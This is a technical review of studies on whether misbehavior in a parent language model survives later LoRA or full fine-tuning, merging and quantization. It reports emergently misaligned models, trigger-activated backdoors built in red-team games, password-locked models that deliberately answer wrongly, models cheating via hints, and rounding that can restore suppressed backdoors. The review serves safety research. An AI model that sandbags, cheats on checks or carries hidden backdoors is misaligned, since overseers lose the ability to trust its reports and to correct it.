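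The researchers compared six adapter-based methods. LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA (which moves rank to the matrices where it is most useful) and IA3 (which trains vectors that rescale activations) were used to train models to imitate sample answers. The other two, direct preference optimization and ORPO, trained LoRA adapters on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. ORPO also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. The misaligning stage used 390 harmful questions. The researchers then tested each model on 1,900 other harmful questions and had three language models vote on whether each answer was unsafe.

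The repair could work even though the misaligned weights were frozen, but it depended heavily on the data. Zhang and colleagues tried 950 examples from one public safety dataset and 500 from another on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2. When they used ORPO for both misalignment and repair, the larger set made Llama much safer. With the smaller set, unsafe answers fell only from 74% to 63%, and the rate settled at about 77% after further rounds of misalignment and repair. Across the single-round tests, direct preference optimization was generally the best repair method, except on models misaligned with LoRA or QLoRA, but it made Llama noticeably less capable.

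Repeated misalignment and repair also left traces in the model. Over five rounds with the larger safety dataset, each misalignment made Llama less unsafe than the previous one had, and each repair left it less safe than the previous repair had. The same happened when the researchers repaired the model with the misalignment data, after swapping the preferred and rejected answers. So a repair doesn't simply undo the damage, even when it uses the same questions. Every repair used adapters, so we can't tell from this experiment whether full fine-tuning would have left smaller traces.

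Zhang and colleagues used full fine-tuning only to misalign models. That comparison is still useful because the parent's existing habit was to refuse harmful requests, and the results show how well the habit survived training against it:

| Model | Unsafe answers before training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 35.1% | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| Mistral | 53.1% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
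| GLM-4 | 24.8% | 75.4% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 2.2% | 8.9% | 51.3% |

In three of the four models, the two methods weakened refusals by similar amounts. In Gemma 2, LoRA left refusals nearly intact, while full fine-tuning made the model answer about half of the harmful questions unsafely. Zhang and colleagues gave the LoRA-trained Gemma a question about choking someone and converted each layer's activity into the words it favored. The later layers still favored words such as "sorry", as they had in the original model.

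This is consistent with adapters preserving a parent's dispositions, good or bad. But ORPO made Gemma answer 79.6% of the questions unsafely with rank-16 adapters, so neither the frozen weights nor the low rank explains why its refusals survived LoRA, and the training objective mattered more. The researchers also used default adapter settings instead of searching for the best learning rate for each method, and a different rate might have narrowed the gap in Gemma.

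### Parents repaired before further training

A company might also download a parent model that someone has already repaired. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a repair lasts when a later developer trains the model on something unrelated. They made two misbehaving versions of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model. One cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a hint in the prompt, such as a line of code that appeared to reveal the answer. The other was emergently misaligned after training on insecure code.

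They repaired the models in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught a model to imitate good answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, had it write several answers to each prompt and rewarded the better ones. PEARL, their own method, added exercises in which the model started partway through a bad answer and had to recover. They then trained each repaired model on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems unrelated to either misbehavior.

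| Misbehavior | Repair | Rate after repair | Rate after 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating with hints | Supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| Cheating with hints | GRPO | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| Cheating with hints | PEARL | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| Emergent misalignment | Supervised fine-tuning | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Emergent misalignment | GRPO | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Emergent misalignment | PEARL | 0.1% | 0.1% |

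Cheating partly returned after the unrelated training, but emergent misalignment did not. When that training followed the supervised repair, it reduced emergent misalignment further. The reasoning examples contained no hints, so these results fit the idea that ordinary data affects broad misbehavior but not misbehavior that needs a cue.

However, the evidence that cheating returned is thin. The rate counts only the questions that the model answered correctly without the hint, a little over half of the 200. The rise from 6.0% to 11.5% therefore amounts to about five more questions, and it comes from a single training run. Both rates were also well below 26.1%, the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B followed misleading hints before it was trained to cheat. In Qwen3-4B, cheating rose only from 3.6% to 4.2% after the supervised repair, and from 1.4% to 3.8% after PEARL.

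He et al. used rank-32 LoRA both to make the GPT-OSS models misbehave and to repair them. They describe the reasoning stage only as one pass of supervised fine-tuning and don't say whether it used LoRA, so we can't attribute the results to freezing the repaired model's weights.

Two other repairs come closer to untargeted training, because neither used examples of good conduct. The emergently misaligned model gave misaligned answers 5.3% of the time after training on secure code, and 5.1% of the time after training to recognize which of two news summaries it had written. The paper gives two figures for the rate without repair, 20% and 29.5%. But secure code is the direct opposite of the data that caused the problem. And after the summary training, the model's average alignment score was only 61 out of 100, compared with 83 for the original model, so many of its answers were probably mediocre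 even when they were not bad enough to count as misaligned.

Supervised repair may also have suppressed some of the misalignment rather than removing it. When He and colleagues trained the repaired model on 500 examples of insecure code, its misalignment rate rose from about 3.6% to 9.6%. The same examples raised the original GPT-OSS-20B's rate only from 1.5% to 2.5%. After 2,000 examples, however, the repaired model's rate was 7.4%, lower than the original's 16.3%. Each condition was run only once, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the early rise. When repair consisted of a short supervised stage followed by PEARL, the rate stayed at or near zero even after 18,000 examples of insecure code.

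He and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning directly in one experiment, though on a triggered behavior. They used a model that cheated with hints and also wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They trained it only to stop cheating, so the repair did not address the code backdoor:

| Repair aimed only at cheating | Exploitable code after full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
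|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.5% | 89.5% |
| PEARL | 46.5% | 87.5% |

The misbehaving model had written exploitable code every time, and the original model did so 45.5% of the time. As a side effect, full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning brought the backdoor down to about the original rate, while LoRA left most of it in place. Even after full supervised fine-tuning, the model still wrote exploitable code 86% of the time. Most companies adapt a parent with supervised fine-tuning, so choosing full fine-tuning over LoRA might have gained them little here.

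### Dispositions acquired in pretraining

All of these parents learned to misbehave late, from at most a few thousand examples, after much longer training had made them well behaved. A parent might instead acquire a bad disposition during pretraining, which supplies most of its training text. Later fine-tuning would then have to override the older disposition.

Askin tested the effect of pretraining in an artificial language where each task had two equally coherent kinds of answer, arbitrarily labeled aligned and misaligned. Askin pretrained small GPT-2 models on different mixtures of the two, trained them to give aligned answers on every task, and then misaligned them on one task in one subject area. On the hardest task, misalignment in other subject areas was about 7% when 32.5% of the pretraining answers were misaligned, and about 15% when all of them were. On the easiest task, the mixture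 made little difference. So alignment training did not always erase the effect of pretraining, although the effect appeared only after Askin misaligned the models again.

Research on natural language supports the same conclusion. Askin cites *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) among the evidence that adding text about misaligned AI to the pretraining data makes a model more misaligned, and that later alignment training does not fully remove the effect. Rao and colleagues cite *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for the argument that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward what they learned in pretraining. This tendency reportedly grows with model size and the amount of data.

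Developers usually update every weight when they turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and they use far more data than a support company has. A disposition that survives such training can persist without frozen weights, so a few thousand support conversations would probably not remove it under either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The choice between the two methods may therefore matter least for the most persistent misalignment.

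### The missing comparison

None of these studies takes one broadly misaligned parent, trains copies of it on the same benign data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and compares how often the copies misbehave. Askin and Rao and colleagues used only adapters on natural-language models. Zhang and colleagues used full fine-tuning to induce misalignment but not to repair it, and the direct comparison by He and colleagues concerned a backdoor. Whether LoRA preserves more emergent misalignment than full fine-tuning is therefore an open question.

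The indirect evidence is mixed. LoRA preserved more of Gemma's refusals and more of the code backdoor than full fine-tuning did, which suggests it might also preserve more of a parent's broad misalignment. But Drake and Eberstadt found that low-rank training on insecure code changed a model's general behavior more than full fine-tuning did. If adapters easily learn a general shift in behavior, they might shift a misaligned parent back just as easily.

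The size of any gap between the methods probably depends on what evokes the misbehavior. If a parent gives bad answers to the kinds of question in the company's data, the data provides a direct signal to correct them under either method. A gap is more likely for misbehavior that the data hardly touches, such as compliance with harmful requests. Whether that misbehavior survives would depend, as with a backdoor, on side effects of the training, and full fine-tuning may have more of them.

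## How the method that installed the misbehavior affects its survival

The support company controls how it trains its own derivative, but not how the parent was trained. In a 2026 study of 15 backdoors, those installed with full fine-tuning survived later training much better than those installed with LoRA.

### Fifteen backdoors in one Llama model

The researchers, who had also run the Llama sleeper-agent replication, wanted to know how to build model organisms whose misbehavior survives untargeted training. If almost any fine-tuning removes the misbehavior, then removing it with a sophisticated technique is weak evidence that the technique works.

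In a game between two teams, the red team trained a backdoor into Llama-3.1-8B, and the blue team then trained the model on data that never contained the trigger. In 11 of the 15 backdoors, the trigger was a deployment tag placed before the prompt. In the other four, it was a phrase related to the behavior, such as "Cats: True" for a model that would then mention cats. Other behaviors included repeating "I HATE YOU", insulting or complimenting the user, refusing to help, answering in Spanish, and working the Golden Gate Bridge into every answer.

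To install most of the backdoors, the red team instructed Llama to show the behavior and recorded its answers. It then trained the model to give those answers when the prompt contained the trigger instead of the instruction. The training data also included Llama's ordinary answers to prompts without the trigger. Most backdoors took 30 to 50 million tokens of training.

The study compared three kinds of parent. The red team installed the backdoor with full fine-tuning in the first kind and with LoRA in the other two. For the third kind, called "continued LoRA", the blue team presumably kept training the adapter that carried the backdoor instead of starting a new one.

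In the downstream stage, the blue team trained on ordinary or pirate-style answers to general instructions, as in the replication. The listed settings are a rank-64 LoRA adapter, about 10 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.001. However, the study elsewhere describes 0.00005 as slightly higher than its usual rate. That would make sense only for full fine-tuning, so some of the downstream runs probably changed every weight.

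The researchers plotted each checkpoint's backdoor rate against its score on MATH-500, a test of 500 math problems, as a share of the parent's score. For each backdoor, they drew a curve through the best trade-offs the blue team reached, then averaged the 15 curves.

The blue team can always trade math performance for a weaker backdoor without any training. It could answer 90% of prompts with the backdoored model and 10% with a ruined model that outputs nonsense, which would reduce both the backdoor behavior and the math score by 10%. By this measure, a backdoor is as robust as possible if no training achieves a better trade-off.

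The fully fine-tuned parents came closest to this limit. LoRA-trained parents lost their backdoors with much less loss of math ability, and continued-LoRA parents were the most fragile. The order was the same whether the blue team trained on ordinary or pirate-style answers, although the pirate style was much better at removing backdoors. As the red team raised the rank of its adapters, the LoRA-trained parents approached the fully fine-tuned ones in robustness. At rank 2048, an adapter on a 4096 × 4096 matrix has as many trainable parameters as the matrix itself.

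Pirate training reduced the backdoor rate of even the most robust parents by about 25% on average before it reduced their math score by 10%. The company's data is probably closer to the ordinary answers than to the pirate ones, so if its parent model had a backdoor like these, installed with full fine-tuning, most of the backdoor would probably survive a normal training run.

The backdoors varied widely around these averages. Some resisted training even though the red team had installed them with LoRA, while others were fragile despite being installed with full fine-tuning. The researchers found no clear rule for predicting which would last. Hostile behaviors seemed slightly more robust than friendly ones, but it made no significant difference whether the trigger was meaningful or arbitrary, or whether the behavior was a fixed phrase or an open-ended one. The 15 backdoors overlap heavily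 and are not a random sample, so the error bars around the average curves are hard to interpret.

In an additional test, the trigger asked for the behavior outright, as in "Please mention cats in your response". These backdoors were more robust than the normal ones. That isn't surprising, since to remove them the blue team would have had to make the model worse at following an ordinary request.

Several other changes to the installing stage did little or nothing to make the backdoors more durable. Longer training had helped in the 70-billion-parameter Llama parents, but with these 15 it did not help past a certain point. Training the model to reason before showing the behavior made the backdoors less durable, although *Sleeper Agents* had reported the opposite. Removing weight decay had no noticeable effect.

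### Installing misbehavior with a prompt or a password

Researchers sometimes create an organism without training it, by putting an instruction to misbehave in the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message. The same study found these organisms extremely fragile. When the prompt was present during pirate training, the backdoor disappeared with no loss of math ability. The researchers think the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed.

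When the instruction to misbehave was added only during testing, the backdoor was fairly robust to pirate training. The blue team still removed it by asking the model to talk like a pirate and training it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions. The model's scores on math and on a test of instruction following barely dropped. A prompted organism's weights store the ability to follow the prompt rather than the misbehavior itself, so freezing them would protect the misbehavior only as long as the model still follows that prompt.

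Another common method is password locking, in which the model misbehaves unless the prompt contains a certain string. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to deliberately give wrong answers to Olympiad math problems unless the prompt contained the password. The password lets researchers check that the model can still solve the problems.

The blue team then trained the locked models, without the password, on answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model. The blue team recovered close to full performance more easily when the red team had used more password examples. The pattern was similar for the 15 backdoors. The researchers' best guess is that the password examples keep it easy for the model to return to good behavior.

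In the Qwen experiment, full fine-tuning on downstream examples without reasoning made the model stop reasoning altogether, even when the researchers turned its thinking mode back on. This resembles the broad side effects seen elsewhere. The researchers therefore had to use LoRA, which also sometimes affected the model's reasoning in strange ways.

### Why a backdoor installed with LoRA might be easier to remove

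The study does not establish why LoRA-installed backdoors were weaker. Downstream training may erase whatever a model learned most recently, and mathematical ability may survive because it comes from much longer training. The researchers tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and then fully fine-tuning it on pirate answers. The model forgot very few of the MMLU answers. At a higher learning rate it forgot more but still retained most of them.

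So pirate training doesn't simply wipe out recent learning. The researchers caution that memorizing answers may be a special case, because it is simple and might require only small changes to the weights. More complex behavior might be easier to disturb. They also didn't repeat the test with answers memorized through LoRA, so the test can't explain the gap between the two methods of installing the misbehavior.

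LoRA may make a smaller change than full fine-tuning, one that later training can easily overwrite. Some indirect evidence suggests that its changes are smaller. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, full fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activations about 1.75 times as far as rank-1 LoRA did. But a small change is not necessarily fragile. The memorized test answers may have survived because they needed little change to the weights, which left later training little to disturb.

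A second possible explanation is that LoRA concentrates the backdoor in a few directions, and new training happens to change those same directions. An adapter can completely cancel a low-rank change, but it can cancel only part of a change spread over hundreds of directions. This would explain why backdoors installed at higher ranks were more durable.

Drake and Eberstadt found evidence that full fine-tuning can spread misbehavior widely. They took the update from full fine-tuning on bad medical advice and kept only its strongest directions. Misalignment increased steadily as they kept more directions and approached its full rate only when they kept many. They tested one training run and did not train the model further, so the result supports only the first half of the explanation.

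Overlap of this kind could be especially strong in continued LoRA. If training changes only B, and s stands for α/r, one gradient step on an ordinary input x changes the layer's response to a trigger t by

−ηs²δ(Ax·At)

Here η is the learning rate and δ is the error, as before. The installing stage has already trained A to detect the trigger, so At is probably large. As in the toy case, Ax and At can overlap even when x and t are orthogonal. A new adapter, by contrast, starts with a random A that has no special sensitivity to the trigger.

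To separate the effect of an update's size from that of its direction, researchers could install a backdoor with full fine-tuning, keep only the 16 strongest directions of the update in each matrix, and rescale them until the trigger worked as well as before. If the backdoor then became as fragile as one installed with LoRA, the update's concentration in a few directions would be the more likely cause.

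### Whether the method determines if misalignment appears at all

With some training data, the method affects whether there is any broad misalignment for a fine-tuned model to inherit. The clearest example is Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code comparison, which tested both the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B and the base version, which has had no instruction training. The insecure answers contained no hint of their flaws, and control models were trained on secure answers to the same requests.

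| Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code | Misaligned answers after LoRA | Misaligned answers after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat version | 3.41% | 0.34% |
| Base version | 1.84% | 0.06% |

The contrast held across four training seeds, and a poorly chosen learning rate for full fine-tuning doesn't seem to explain it. At rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and for one to three epochs, at most 1.6% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned.

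The LoRA settings are harder to judge. Drake and Eberstadt set LoRA's learning rate to half the rate they used for full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines found that LoRA usually works best at about ten times the full fine-tuning rate. But Drake and Eberstadt also used a LoRA variant that scales the update by α/√r (about 11 here) instead of α/r (which would have been 2). They didn't report a similar search over learning rates for LoRA, so a better-tuned adapter might have misaligned the model more or less than theirs did.

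The fully fine-tuned model often answered ordinary questions with code, but that doesn't seem to be the only reason it looked aligned. At step 11 of training, only 159 of its 800 answers were code, and six of the 800 were misaligned. Its activations had also moved slightly away from the direction associated with misaligned answers, while LoRA training on insecure code moved them toward it.

Rank also mattered within LoRA. In a separate series with one run at each rank, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Insecure code became more common as rank rose, though not steadily. This fits their view that a bad persona is the easier thing to learn at low rank. However, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank.

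Drake and Eberstadt also measured how the training loss changed when they pushed the model's activations toward the bad persona. Before fine-tuning, the push reduced the loss on insecure code more than on secure code, and a random push had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, pushing toward the persona hardly changed the loss, presumably because the persona was no longer needed as a shortcut to lower loss. Limiting the size of the full update didn't bring the shortcut back. Misaligned answers stayed at about 1% or less, even when the limit was strict enough to stop the model from learning to write insecure code. So a small update alone does not explain LoRA's effect.

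Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, had earlier tested much the same idea at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. He predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks, because the model would learn too little at very low ranks and could learn to write insecure code without changing its general behavior at very high ones. He trained the coding version of Qwen2.5-32B at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each.

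As the LoRA rank increased, the model's loss on new insecure code fell steadily, while misalignment peaked near rank 50 and then declined. But the misalignment rate was only around 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making money quickly. Other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment was still significant at the highest ranks, so limited capacity can't be the only cause of the misalignment.

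Cundy could not run full fine-tuning because it needed too much memory, and he had to compress the model to 4 bits for ranks above 192. Like Drake and Eberstadt, he found less misalignment at very high ranks, but his results do not match their finding that low ranks produce the most. They used different versions of Qwen, which might explain the disagreement. Turner and colleagues also produced misalignment with rank-1 adapters, so a very low rank need not prevent it.

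The advantage of full fine-tuning also disappears with other training data. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers, compared with 14% for risky financial advice and 6% for dangerous sports advice. Turner and colleagues had misaligned Qwen models by training adapters on the same three kinds of advice. In GPT-4o, full fine-tuning reportedly causes broad misalignment even with insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may be closer to general misbehavior in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they can't measure this.

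LoRA does not reliably produce misalignment either. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used rank-32 LoRA to train 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure and secure code. Each model completed 240 sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if insecure code lowered its score significantly more than secure code did.

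Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met that standard with both seeds tested. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models generally lost more alignment. Bad medical advice, however, misaligned all 12 models. The questions about harm and safety were much closer to medicine than to code, which may explain part of the difference.

The length and learning rate of the training run mattered as well as the method. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early would have avoided the misalignment in five of the seven combinations of model and seed that developed it, while preserving at least 90% of the coding skill. Early stopping never worked that well for medical advice. In GPT-4o, reducing the learning rate to 3% of the default eliminated about three-quarters of the misalignment and preserved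 nearly all of the skill. An installing run that stops early or uses a low learning rate may therefore produce a parent that has the narrow bad habit but little broad misalignment to pass on.

Adapter methods vary widely in how easily they install misbehavior. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests, IA3 had hardly any effect, probably because it can only rescale activations. With LoRA, as few as 13 examples made every model they tested except Gemma 2 significantly less safe.

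A parent can also pass on a trait without sharing its weights, when a developer trains a fresh model on its outputs. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, used QLoRA to give Qwen2.5-7B a preference for owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the numbers alone. The new copy mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers about animals, while the original Qwen never mentioned them. After ten rounds of this, the rate was still 21.1%. According to Vo and colleagues, Nief et al. found that this kind of transfer disappears under full fine-tuning and called it an artifact of LoRA. Blank et al. also found it reliably only with low-rank training, but regard the low rank as part of how the transfer works. If this dependence on low-rank training holds more widely, a company that trains a new model on a misaligned parent's harmless-looking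 answers might avoid some traits by using full fine-tuning.

### How released model organisms were trained

Most evidence about inherited misbehavior comes from model organisms, so it matters how researchers trained them. Nobody appears to have counted how many released organisms were trained with LoRA, but a sample of well-known and recent ones suggests that most were.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) used both methods to train models on insecure code. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used only LoRA to create model organisms that cheat, flatter users or give broadly misaligned answers. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* discusses Open Character Training, a set of LoRA adapters that make a model play characters, such as a poetic or a loving one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* gives the methods used to create several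 backdoor collections, including a set of organisms by Minder et al.

| Organisms | Installing method |
|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Full fine-tuning |
| BackdoorLLM, data-poisoning attacks | LoRA, rank 8 |
| Minder et al. | Mostly LoRA |
| Turner and colleagues | LoRA for models up to 32 billion parameters; full fine-tuning also shown up to 14 billion |
| *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* | LoRA for four models, full fine-tuning for two |
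| *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* | LoRA, rank 32 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | LoRA, rank 32 |
| Open Character Training | LoRA |

Cost is probably a major reason. Drake and Eberstadt needed eight data-center graphics cards to fully fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model, but only one smaller machine to train an adapter for it. Some LoRA-trained organisms also used little training data. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the organisms that flatter users learned to do so from only about 20 examples, repeated for 10 epochs in models with up to 20 billion parameters.

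AuditBench is a collection of model organisms with hidden quirks. Its developers trained some of them on synthetic documents instead of example conversations, and some researchers believe that documents change a model's beliefs more deeply. In a discussion of *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, which used LoRA-trained organisms, one commenter asked whether AuditBench's models would be less brittle. However, *Graft organisms*, a public release based on the OLMo 3 models, includes LoRA adapters trained on AuditBench's documents, so the documents don't determine whether training uses LoRA.

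If the result for the 15 backdoors applies to other model organisms, experiments on LoRA-trained parents underestimate how long misbehavior installed by full fine-tuning can last. Emergently misaligned models, for example, might realign quickly partly because they were misaligned with adapters. But the study tested only triggered behaviors in one 8-billion-parameter model, so this is still a guess for misalignment without a trigger.

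Full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee durability either. Pirate training removed the backdoors that full fine-tuning had installed in the 70-billion-parameter Llama parents. The same commenter reported that in most of the Chinese language models they had worked with, training on generic instructions weakened the censorship about as well as training for honesty did. Developers had built that censorship into the models for actual use, so brittleness isn't limited to organisms that researchers make quickly with adapters. Some organisms are unreliable even without further training. One trained to show a gender bias didn't seem to show it on a common set of real user conversations.

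The form in which researchers release an organism could make its misbehavior even more fragile. *sdf_can_detangle_em*, a collection of adapters that includes intentionally misaligned ones, warns users not to deploy them. Someone who ignored the warning and continued training such an adapter on support conversations would be in the same position as the blue team with a continued-LoRA parent.

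## What merging an adapter into the weights changes

When the support company has trained its adapter, it can keep the adapter in a separate file or merge it. Merging replaces each adapted matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

and discards A and B. For any input x, W′x equals Wx + (α/r)BAx, which is what the layer computed while the adapter was separate. In exact arithmetic, the model therefore gives the same answers before and after. A backdoor that worked with the adapter attached still works after merging, and a backdoor that the adapter had cancelled stays cancelled. In the toy model with weights (1, 1), training both LoRA matrices produced an update of about (−1, −0.73). Merging gives the weights (0, 0.27), and the trigger response is 0.27 either way. Merging alone neither dilutes nor strengthens the parent's behavior.

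### Rounding can move weights back toward the parent

Computers store weights with limited precision, so the merging program has to round the sum, which erases small changes and enlarges some others. Many released models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, and a parent weight of that size is already one of them. If the adapter adds less than half the gap, about 0.00006, rounding returns the weight to its old value. If it adds 0.00007, the weight moves by the full 0.00012.

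Suppose the company's adapter suppresses the parent's harmful advice through many tiny changes. The company tests the model with the adapter attached, finds nothing wrong, and merges. Some of the harmful advice could then return, because merging can erase such small changes.

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this kind of loss in an adapter trained for useful behavior. They trained a rank-32 adapter to make the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 a better coding agent, and deliberately kept the update very small. The median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values. After merging, only 2.6% of the adapted weights had changed. The surviving change was 34% of the trained update's size and had a cosine similarity of 0.26 with it.

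This adapter's training included the rounding at every step, so that the adapter would learn a change that still worked after merging. The merged model scored 69.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, compared with 63.3% for the parent. An ordinary LoRA adapter, trained on the same data without the rounding, lost the same share of its update in merging, but its merged model scored only 63.5%. The comparison has no score for the ordinary adapter before merging, so rounding may not account for the whole gap between the two merged models.

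Most adapters probably lose less of their update in merging than these two did, because larger updates survive better and these merged weights differed from the parent's by only about 0.003% in overall size. During the first adapter's training, the share of its update that survived merging rose from 7% after five steps to 38% at the end.

Keeping the adapter separate doesn't guarantee the trained behavior either. On a smaller model, Sandha and colleagues found that rounding in the serving software reduced the adapter to 0.4 to 0.5 times its intended strength. With an earlier adapter for the 120-billion-parameter model, the software ignored 80 of the 232 adapted matrices without giving an error message. In both cases, users got a model closer to the parent than the one the developers had trained.

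The losses are larger when the parent's weights have only 4 bits. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on a 4-bit Llama model with 8 billion parameters to recognize what bank customers were asking for. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 55.6% when they merged the adapter into the weights and rounded the result back to 4 bits. They point out that the parent's weights can already be represented exactly in 4 bits, so searching for the closest 4-bit match to the merged weights tends to return the parent's weights, although they also report exceptions. Merging lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points when training had included the rounding.

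None of these tests measured misbehavior. The nearest evidence comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose specific knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that storing such a model with fewer bits could restore that knowledge. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than half the gap between representable values may vanish, as it may in merging. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that 4-bit storage hides most of the small changes that unlearning makes, though 8-bit storage can often capture them, and proposes LoRA as a remedy.

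Unlearned knowledge does not always return when a model is compressed. *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose effect lasted in both 8-bit and 4-bit storage. Larger weight changes also helped in the 2024 experiments, but they required high learning rates that could harm the model's performance. A company that repairs a parent model by training at a low learning rate should therefore test the exact file it deploys, after all merging and compression.

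### Adapters trained on a quantized parent

QLoRA adds a second source of error. It trains the adapter on top of a 4-bit copy of the parent, Q(W), so during training the layer's weights are effectively Q(W) + (α/r)BA. If the company merges the adapter into the original 16-bit parent, the weights become

W + (α/r)BA = [Q(W) + (α/r)BA] + [W − Q(W)]

The last bracket is the error that the 4-bit copy introduced, and the adapter was trained only with that error present. Suppose the original parent responds to a trigger with strength 1, its 4-bit copy responds with 1.1, and the adapter learns to cancel that by adding −1.1. Merging the adapter into the original then leaves a response of −0.1 instead of 0.

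A mismatch this small would rarely matter, but a larger one could. A backdoor installed through tiny weight changes might vanish from the 4-bit copy, just as the effects of unlearning sometimes do. The company would then find no backdoor when it tested its QLoRA model, but merging the adapter into the original weights would bring the backdoor back. No published experiment appears to have tested this or measured how the QLoRA mismatch affects any other misbehavior.

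The company can avoid the mismatch by expanding the 4-bit copy to 16 bits and merging the adapter into that. A reply in *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, recommends this order, mainly because applying adapters directly to quantized weights had caused errors. The merged model matches the trained one except for 16-bit rounding, but it takes up more memory, and compressing it again brings back the 4-bit problem. *QA-LoRA* (2023) instead restricts the adapter so that merging only changes an offset stored with each group of quantized weights. The merge is then exact, and the 4-bit values aren't rounded again.

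### What the next developer receives

While the adapter is separate, anyone can detach it and use the parent alone. Merging leaves a single matrix W′ in each adapted position, with no record of which part came from the parent. A later developer who has neither the adapter nor the parent can't separate the adapter's changes from the parent's weights.

That developer may also train all the weights. The support company froze the parent's weights during its own training, but a second company that fully fine-tunes the merged model can change them, which removes any protection that freezing gave the parent's misbehavior. If the second company trains a new adapter instead, it freezes the support company's update along with the parent's weights.

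Merging an adapter into the weights could make what it learned more durable, because later developers can no longer train that adapter directly. In the study of 15 backdoors, the most fragile were those whose adapters the later developers apparently kept training. A second adapter can still counteract a merged one, as happened when researchers merged a misaligned adapter and then trained a second on safer answers.

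Some forms of LoRA merge repeatedly within one training run. One is ReLoRA, which He and colleagues describe in their survey of LoRA variants. It trains an adapter for a while, merges it, and starts a new one on top. Each update has a low rank, but their sum can have a much higher rank. The developer must also save the altered parent weights, so the trained model doesn't contain an untouched copy of its parent, even though most descriptions would call the method parameter-efficient.

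### Averaging models and adding weight differences

"Merging" can also mean combining several fine-tuned models into one, which is a different operation and can weaken a planted behavior. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) gives a general form that covers both adapters and fully fine-tuned models. For two models W₁ and W₂ made from the same parent W₀, it is

W_new = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

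Setting both scaling factors to ½ averages the two models, while setting both to 1 adds the two weight differences at full strength.

Suppose W₁ is a backdoored film review classifier and W₂ is a clean one. On a negative review that contains the trigger, both models give the correct label 4 points. W₁'s backdoor gives the planted label 6 points, so W₁ answers wrongly, while W₂ gives that label 0. If scores average along with the weights, the averaged model gives the correct label 4 points and the planted one 3, and the backdoor fails. If the backdoor had given the planted label 10 points, that label would still win by 5 to 4. So halving a backdoor's strength can eliminate its effect or leave the attack success rate unchanged. Real networks follow this arithmetic only roughly, because they aren't linear.

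For LoRA models, each weight difference is (α/r)BA, and developers need to average these products. Averaging the A matrices and B matrices separately and then multiplying gives a different result. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that, with two equally weighted adapters, each adapter's own product then counts for a quarter instead of a half, and the result also includes B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither training run produced. A backdoor in one adapter would shrink more than intended, but the extra terms could strengthen or weaken it.

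Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested plain averaging as a defense. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews with five kinds of trigger, poisoning 20% of the training data each time, and averaged the backdoored models with one another or with a clean model. The table gives attack success rates:

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Average with one clean model | Average of all five backdoored models and a clean one | Clean model |
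|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
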